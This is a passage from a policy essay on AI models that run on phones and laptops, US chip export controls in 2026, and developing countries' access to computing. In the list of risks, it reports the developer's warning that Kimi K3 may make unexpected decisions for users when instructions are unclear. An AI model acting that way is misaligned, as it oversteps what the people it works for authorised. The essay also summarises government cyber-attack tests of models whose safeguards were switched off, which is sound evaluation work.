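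A good phone in 2026 has 12 GB of memory, which the operating system and other apps share. The phone can hold the 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3 would need about 29 times the phone's entire memory even at one bit per weight.

Developers therefore start with fewer weights and try to recover the lost ability through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Ordinary training text shows the small model only which word came next. The larger model can also supply its probability *p* for every possible next word, and training adjusts the small model's probabilities *q* to minimize −Σ *p* log *q*. After "the capital of Australia is", the larger model might give Canberra 95 percent and Sydney 4 percent, so the small model also learns that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer.

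Apple distilled its 2026 phone models from Google's Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Google used the same method for its two smallest open-weight models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives their sizes as 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB.

Quantisation shrinks the file further by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a program might round every weight in a group to a whole number from −8 to 7 and store one multiplier for the group. With a multiplier of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 3, which the phone reads back as 0.3. Apple reduces the loss of accuracy by training its models with the rounding in place, so the weights adjust to it.

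The most extreme compression keeps only the sign of each weight. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight Alibaba model that the company cut from 54 GB to 3.9 GB so that it fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. The compressed model uses an average of 1.125 bits per weight, which is what one sign bit per weight plus a 16-bit multiplier for every 128 weights would take.

Apple can also run a model too large to fit in the phone's memory. Its best phone model has 20 billion weights, which are kept in flash, the slower storage that holds photos and apps. For each request, the phone loads into memory the 1 to 4 billion weights that suit the task. Loading from flash is too slow to swap weights for every word, so the phone chooses a set at the start and changes it only occasionally.

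### What phone models can do

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) published scores for 41 compressed models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The score averages five tests: using software tools, following instructions, recalling facts, answering graduate-level science questions and solving competition mathematics. The ranking depends heavily on how long the user is willing to wait:

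| Model | Score with long answers allowed | Score with one minute per answer | Time for a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 seconds |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 seconds |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61 | 14 | More than 25 seconds |

Nanbeige's model solved 96 percent of the mathematics problems, but it writes only 14 tokens a second, so it rarely finishes its reasoning within a minute. Liquid AI ran the speed tests and helped choose the timing method, which Artificial Analysis checked, but Liquid AI also makes the two LFM models.

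Phone models are much weaker at recalling facts and at long tasks. The best of them answered 15 percent of the factual questions correctly, and small models score near zero on tests that require many steps of independent work. That matters for security because breaking into a network takes many steps. AISI's simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens each. An iPhone writing 55 tokens a second would need three weeks to produce that many, although some of those tokens are read rather than written, and reading is faster.

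### How far they lag

Estimates of how far models on consumer devices lag behind the best models depend on the device and the test. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

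Phones are further behind. In April 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated from a single coding test that models on phones took 23 months to match GPT-4o. On science questions, Qwen3.5 9B scored 79 percent in August 2026. The first closed model to do as well in Epoch AI's records was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The two models may have been tested differently, but a lag of one and a half to two years on narrow tests seems a fair estimate.

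Laptops with a lot of memory can run more capable models. The best open-weight model a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run scored 10 on Artificial Analysis's main index in May 2024 and 47 two years later, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The laptop's memory limit had not changed, so the gain came from better models and heavier compression.

If the two-year lag applied to hacking, a model running on a phone could match Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability around mid-2028. None of these estimates is based on hacking, and small models' weakness on long tasks suggests that it would take phones longer. Either way, defenders would have far more time than the six or seven months before open-weight models of any size catch up.

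### The retail test of 2000

Encryption rules had a mass-market exemption because officials could not sensibly license products that millions of people bought. Under the January 2000 rule, a product counted as retail if the public could easily get it and it met four other conditions. Applied to AI models that run on a local device, the test gives these results:

| Condition in 2000 | Model built into a phone | Open-weight model for phones | Model that a firm adapts for one client |
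|---|---|---|---|
| Generally available to the public | Yes | Yes, since free downloads counted | No |
| User cannot easily change it | Yes | No | Depends on the contract |
| Needs little support from the maker | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Not customised for a buyer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not network infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Retail product?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

Apple's phone models and Google's Gemini Nano would pass, but Gemma 4 E2B would fail because anyone can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Failing would have mattered little in 2000 because published source code had a separate, even lighter rule that required only a notice. If officials treated published weights the same way, the full burden would fall on a company that adapts a small model for a single customer, such as a foreign hospital.

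Even that company might not need a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration also classified a product as retail if it did the same job as one already classified as retail. A similar rule for AI would exempt a custom model no more capable than the one in an ordinary phone. That seems right, because refusing a licence would not keep any capability from the buyer.

Export rules were more lenient toward encryption products that were widely sold, but wide sale increases the harm a dangerous AI model can do. Regulators should not treat a model that could break into hospital computers more leniently because a million people have bought it. A sensible exemption for AI would depend on tests of what the model can do, not on how the seller distributes it. Most models that run on phones today would pass these tests easily.

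The one-time review of 2000 would also need to change, because a phone maker could add untested abilities when it replaces its model in a software update.

### Control after release

Someone who runs Nanbeige's model on a phone in flight mode sends no data to anyone. The developer cannot switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Fable, and it has no log to give the police, so any control has to be applied before the model reaches the phone or through the phone itself.

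Developers can test a small model for dangerous abilities before they publish it, but the compute thresholds in current laws would rarely require them to. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. The EU's threshold is about 14 times higher, and the American ones are about 140 times higher. The tests would also have to suit small models, since Artificial Analysis found that benchmarks built for leading models barely distinguish one small model from another.

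Apple and Google can reject an app from their stores, but users often download the model separately. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of a puzzle game that uses a local model, reports that the model file was about 2.6 GB and took 10 to 30 minutes to download. *Run an LLM and Whisper on the Phone, With No Server Bill* (Almog, 2026) describes a toolkit that lets an iPhone or Android app run any model in a common file format. A store could approve such an app without knowing which model its users would later load. Android owners can also install apps from outside the store, and laptop owners can install software without using a store at all.

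Google has more control over Gemini Nano, the model built into Android. Apps request the model from a part of the system called AICore instead of carrying their own copies, according to the software firm NineTwoThree (2026). Google can therefore update the model or refuse an app access to it. Such changes could affect many people, because Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026).

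But the newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on the open-weight model Gemma 4 (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). Anyone Google cut off from the built-in model could download Gemma 4 and run it instead.

**Limits on consumer chips.** Gomes argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, so governments should concentrate on hardware, which they can trace. That argument is good for data centres, where a few companies buy most of the chips, but it works poorly for phones, which people buy by the hundred million and use for photographs, games and maps as well as AI. Compression also weakens hardware limits. PrismML made its model 14 times smaller without any change to the phone, so a limit that kept the 54 GB model off phones would not have stopped the 3.9 GB version.

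Testing a model before release is the best remaining option, but it works only once for each model. The maker of a built-in model can still correct a mistake through an update if the phone's owner installs it.

### The privacy cost of control inside the device

A government could go further and require phones to police the models that run on them. The cost to privacy depends on the design:

- **A filter that refuses dangerous requests and reports nothing.** This costs the least privacy, but somebody has to decide what the filter blocks, and the owner may have no way to inspect the list.
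- **A filter that reports suspicious requests.** The phone would create the log that local use avoids. People ask a local model about their health, their money and their messages because the questions stay on the phone.
- **A permit that the phone must renew online.** This would let a government withdraw a model, but the phone would have to identify itself regularly, and the model would stop working for anyone who was offline for too long.

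Reporting is the closest of these to key escrow, but it would intrude further. Police needed a court order to listen to a particular Clipper phone, while a reporting filter would have to examine every request to find the few it should report.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its servers. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. It now promises that its AI models run only on the device or on servers that do not store users' data, and a reporting requirement would break that promise.

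None of these controls would stop a determined attacker, who could use a laptop with an older operating system. As with 40-bit encryption, the controls would mostly burden people who use whatever comes with their device.

### The case for access

Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* lists four reasons for running a model locally. Private data stays on the device, the developer pays no server bill, the model works without a connection, and answers start sooner because nothing has to travel to a server. Bonggolto reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (July 2026) that a Pixel 10 could plan a trip, suggest recipes and control household devices offline.

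Availability should matter most where connections are poor or expensive, but the evidence for this is weak. The Alliance argues the point without giving figures on use in these places, and Google's examples would suit a phone owner with a reliable connection just as well. A clinic without internet access could benefit more than such an owner if it could afford the phone, but it would need to supply reference documents because the model gets most factual questions wrong.

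The phones that run these models well are expensive. Gemini Nano 4 requires at least 12 GB of memory, according to NineTwoThree. In August, Keverenge counted seven phones that supported it, all new Pixels or Samsung foldables (*Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, 2026). Google extended some related features to the Pixel 10 and a Motorola phone in November (Thirumalai, *Gemini Intelligence*, 2026).

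### The memory shortage

AI data centres have made memory scarce, and phone makers are passing the cost on to buyers. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that memory made up 59 percent of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026. Demand for hosted AI is therefore raising the price of phones that could run AI models on the device.

IDC, another research firm, expects makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Their share of all phones would be 19 percent in 2027, compared with about 42 percent in 2025, a figure calculated from IDC's forecasts of the yearly decline. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a forecast that the average phone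 will cost $682 in 2027.

Phone shipments are expected to fall most in poorer regions. In February, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) predicted that shipments to the Middle East and Africa would fall 20.6 percent in 2026, the steepest drop of any region, and wrote that phones under $100 had become permanently uneconomical to make. In May, IDC (2026) expected North American shipments to fall only 6.3 percent, because most buyers there choose expensive phones.

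In February IDC expected a small recovery in 2027, but by December it expected a further fall of 12.6 percent. The later figures may also prove wrong, but the revisions so far have suggested a worse outlook for people who buy cheap phones.

Buyers may also get less memory for their money. IDC warns that a phone that had 12 GB a year earlier might now have 8 GB at the same price (Tiger Brokers, *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*). In August, Google raised the price of its Pixel Pro phones and cut the memory of the basic versions to 12 GB (Radochia 2026, *The Pixel 11 Pro is setting a dangerous precedent for Android upgrades*). An 8 GB phone meets the minimum that *Less Is More* gives for Gemma 4 E2B but cannot run Gemini Nano 4.

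Cheaper phones can still hold very small models. The smallest that Artificial Analysis tested used 0.4 GB, but the fastest, which had 230 million weights, scored only 27. Better compression may let cheaper phones run stronger models. It has made PrismML's model small enough to run on a phone, but the phone needs as much memory as an iPhone 17 Pro.

For now, Google offers phones with little memory a hosted model. On November 18 it made its Gemini app available on more of these phones (Logan, 2026, *The Gemini app is now available on lower-memory Android devices*). The app relies on Google's servers, so it needs a connection, and an order like the one Anthropic received in June could cut off its users abroad. Owners of expensive phones would still have the model stored on their device.

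## Developing countries' access to chips and models

People with cheap phones depend on models that run in data centres, and most developing countries have few of the chips those data centres need. A US rule introduced in November 2026 requires a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Singapore and four developing countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand). It also requires a licence to send them to data centres anywhere that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

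### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule with two main controls on chip exports. The rule took effect immediately, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

Since 2022 Chinese companies have been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Libya and Sudan. Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

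Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Several data centres count as one if they are networked to work as a unit. The licence requirement can also apply later, if a data centre that bought its chips for local customers starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The control does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose what an online shopper or social media user sees next.

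Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the five named countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt. In return, BIS receives monthly reports on the chips, quantities and recipients, according to Queiroz (2026) in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*.

Some invented examples show how the two controls combine:

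| Who wants the chips, and for what | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company, to serve Malaysian hospitals | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia, to serve the same hospitals | No, but BIS gets monthly reports |
| The same American data centre, to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A Kenyan company, to serve Kenyan hospitals | No |
| A Kenyan company, to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
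| A Kenyan company, to run a Chinese retailer's shopping recommendations | No |

Buyers in Kenya and most other poor countries need no licence for their own use now that the AI Diffusion Rule and its caps are gone. Countries that needed a licence before 2025, such as Egypt and Pakistan, still need one. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five, and BIS warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

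The 12 million TPP limit is fixed, so it will go out of date, like the 40-bit limit and the compute thresholds. With 760 H100s, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years. If training methods keep improving sixfold a year, by late 2028 a developer could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about six weeks.

### The evidence of diversion

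The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the licence requirement for the five countries by a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It gave a different reason for the control on renting, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't move them. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it aims to stop companies getting around the limits on shipments.

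Most of the public evidence of diversion concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that American investigators began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) describes an allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. Indonesian officials who raided a subsidiary found server racks without their chips, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

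On November 24 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist. The official notice cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips but does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that his government had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants in the country.

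The evidence is therefore serious, but most of it concerns one network of companies, which officials could have blacklisted without a rule for whole countries. They can reasonably answer that a blacklist reaches only companies they can name, and that a smuggler can set up a new company in days. The timing also suggests a political motive. The rule came out three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the department as scrambling to look tough after news stories that it had ignored smuggling.

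In January 2026 the United States eased its limits on selling certain advanced chips even to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each such product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

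The case against Brazil is the weakest. Queiroz found no Brazilian company named in the rule and no example of diversion there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) also notes the lack of an explanation and suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, in Ceará state. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* points to a data centre in Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If these accounts are right, officials required licences for a whole country because of one foreign customer, which the control on renting could have covered.

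### How the countries responded

None of the five governments refused outright to cooperate. Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted place to do business and began talks with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a route for American chips to China and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its companies how the rule would affect them, and Brazil's government began its own assessment, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

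Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The trade minister told operators to comply and promised to notify all 117 approved projects, but also said that he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, saying on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but not conditions that kept Chinese or other companies from investing and producing for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His position does little to help a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, because the control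 on renting applies to advanced American chips regardless of who owns the data centre.

By December 6 Anwar had told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the damage, with tens of thousands of jobs possibly at risk (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). Nobody has measured the loss yet. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, told Mustaffa that lenders had become choosier about projects with many Chinese customers. A former project manager guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. But he added that operators reserve more electricity than they need to lock in the price, so some of that capacity may have been doubtful from the start.

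Brazil complains that American chip controls are unfair because a Brazilian company building a data centre may need an American licence for its chips, while an American company building one in the same city does not. To make the country less dependent on foreign computing, the Brazilian government also plans to spend about R$1 billion expanding AI computing at a public research laboratory. The expansion may take thousands of advanced chips, and Brazil could approve the budget and choose a supplier but still have to wait for American permission.

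### Where the computing power is

Even without the rule, developing countries have very little of the world's AI computing power. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, meaning a cluster of data centres that rents computing to anyone. Only 30 of those countries offered the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China had about 15 percent. All other countries, including Japan and all of Europe, shared the remaining tenth.

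| What the study calls the country | What its cloud regions offer |
|---|---|
| "Compute North" | Chips good enough to train models |
| "Compute South" | Chips good enough only to run them |
| "Compute Desert" | No AI chips |

These figures predate much of Malaysia's data center boom, but mapping capacity by location can also make a country look better supplied than it is. Foreign companies own or rent much of the capacity in Malaysia, so a local university has no special claim on a data center in Johor that serves a Chinese developer.

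Prices explain why most countries can hope to run models but not to train the best ones. At about $30,000 per H100, roughly the 2024 price, the 39,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ run would cost $1.2 billion. Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million at the same price, before power, cooling and staff. A poor country's finance ministry could afford that, but a district hospital could not. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year, so the same computing should cost half as much after two years. However, the best models keep getting bigger, and the shortage of memory chips is now pushing prices up.

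### Which models people use

A country that cannot train a model has to use someone else's, and open-weight models are increasingly Chinese. Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over a year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

Those figures are worldwide, and they count downloads rather than users. One programmer testing a model can download it many times, while a ministry that serves thousands of people may download it once. In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells rival services, estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Much of that was probably DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's servers, so the estimate is little help in working out who runs the weights.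 Some local projects do build on the weights, such as Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Uganda that used Qwen to make its Sunflower models for Ugandan languages.

The choice is easy to understand because the weights are free and a team can retrain them for a language that American companies neglect. An order like the June shutdown also would not have affected Sunflower's users.

Reliance on Chinese weights has risks too:

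- **Supply.** Beijing's October draft could make the strongest new models harder to publish.
- **Behaviour.** Moonshot itself warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. A ministry that lets the model act on its records needs staff who can set strict limits.
- **Content.** Chinese models often avoid subjects that are sensitive in China or repeat the official line. Retraining can reduce this, but a small team may not find every case.
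- **Politics.** Washington could make avoiding Chinese models a condition of a chip licence. It has not done so, but Malaysia's talks with the United States show how one concession can become part of a larger bargain.

People who use DeepSeek's own app instead of a local copy also send their questions to a Chinese company.

### The likeness to encryption

In 1998 a foreign subsidiary of an American company could get strong encryption almost anywhere, while a local competitor outside the 45 listed countries had to use 56-bit encryption or wait for a decision. The treatment of American-owned data centres in Malaysia and Brazil follows the same pattern. The exemption for recommender systems also resembles the earlier one for software that handled only bank payments, because officials thought both uses could do little harm. Both country lists were hard to predict from outside. Officials left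 India off the 1998 list and put Brazil on the 2026 one, and companies in neither country could see what they would have to change.

Data centres now have to find out who owns each large customer, much as encryption exporters had to name the final buyer. This is easier for a data centre with a few large customers than for a company selling through resellers.

Chip controls differ from the TEA1 case because buyers know what they are getting. Police forces with TEA1 radios relied on a weak cipher for decades without knowing it. A Malaysian company that is refused a chip licence knows at once, and can rent computing power from an American cloud company, buy weaker chips or apply again. Its government can complain, as Anwar did within two weeks. Buyers of weaker chips also know their limits, since Nvidia published the H800's slower connection speed. A refused licence still reduces a country's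 capacity, because fewer local engineers learn to run large systems and more of the country's data goes abroad.

Hosted models come closer to creating false security. A hospital that builds its work around an American model may assume that the model will always be available, and customers learned in June that it might not be. But they found out within hours, and nobody read their records in the meantime.

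The two controls also differ in who profits. Encryption rules sent foreign customers to companies like Brokat, so the American software industry fought them. The chip rule sends customers in five countries to American cloud companies, so those companies have less reason to object. Nvidia may lose sales, but Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips to replace it. The commercial pressure that helped end the encryption controls will probably be weaker this time.

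### Proposals for wider access

| Proposal | Security it keeps | Who gains access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | A government can still suspend a dangerous model, with notice and reasons | Countries with enough weight to negotiate | The supplying government, which gives up leverage |
| Regional pooled computing | Inspectors can visit a few buildings and check who uses the chips | Universities, ministries and firms in member countries | Member governments |
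| Chips with built-in controls | Smuggled chips reveal that they have moved | Buyers who now need a licence | Buyers, through price and loss of control |
| Trusted access for defenders | The model stays on its developer's servers | Approved security teams | Developers or aid budgets |
| A global framework | Common limits, if the United States and China accept them | Poor countries gain a say before they gain chips | All members |

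**Access guarantees.** Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries negotiate guarantees of access to hosted models, because businesses in allied countries had no contractual remedy in June. The American government would have to bind itself, since contracts usually excuse a developer that obeys a government order. It could promise, for example, to give written reasons for a suspension, set an end date and keep hospitals and other essential users connected while it lasts. Malaysia might get such a guarantee because Google has a $15 billion project there. Malawi has much less to offer and would do better to negotiate through the African Union. Unless Congress made the agreement law, it would depend on each president keeping to it.

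**Pooled computing.** Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that smaller countries pool their computing capacity, as European countries already do with publicly funded supercomputers. Ten governments sharing the $2 million for 64 accelerators would pay $200,000 each, and one building with a list of users is easier to inspect than ten. A shared centre could run the best open-weight models, retrain them in local languages and give universities time on the machines, but it would be far too small to train a leading model. The host country could cut off the other members in a dispute, so they would need guarantees of access. A centre in Indonesia or Brazil would need an American licence for its chips, while one in Kenya would not unless it served many Chinese companies.

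**Chips with built-in controls.** Gomes wants chips that can prove where they are and what they are running, under an international body. The proof of location is simple in principle. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that the factory built in, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no farther away than:

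distance = 200,000 km/s × time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly may be in Johor but cannot be in China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A buyer who accepted such checks could reasonably ask to buy chips without a licence. The checks would also have quickly revealed the missing chips in Indonesia.

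Location checks would not replace the control on renting, because a chip in Johor reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. Catching a forbidden user would require the chip or the data centre to report what the chip is doing, which is much more intrusive. The nearest precedent is the Clipper chip, which foreign governments were never likely to buy. Buyers might accept a location check that reveals only a distance, but a chip that Washington could read or disable would drive them towards Huawei as soon as Huawei had enough chips to sell.

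**Trusted access for defenders.** The strongest closed models find and exploit flaws that open-weight ones miss. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July. In ten attempts, it broke through a simulated company network once, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. It never gained full control using any of 41 flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get weaker results, but approved defenders could get close to these.

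At present the approved defenders are mostly organisations that American companies and officials know. A developing country's computer emergency team could join them at little risk, since the model would stay hosted. The developer or an aid agency would have to pay for the computing.

Staffing limits how much developing countries can gain from access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful break-ins still use familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and unchanged passwords. A power company with two technicians gains little from a list of 500 new flaws, but an attacker would gain a lot if the list leaked. Money for repairs should therefore come with access, and in the poorest countries it should come before access.

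**A global framework.** On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Of the five proposals, only this one would give every developing country a seat. The Wassenaar Arrangement has limited membership, and the United States wrote its 1998 encryption list and its November rule alone.

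A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and a framework that left licensing to each government, as Wassenaar does, would not have stopped the November rule. It could still require a government to publish its reasons for putting a country on a list and to give that country a way to get off it. Brazil has been given neither. These requirements would do little harm to US security, because officials could keep the names of suspects and informants secret.
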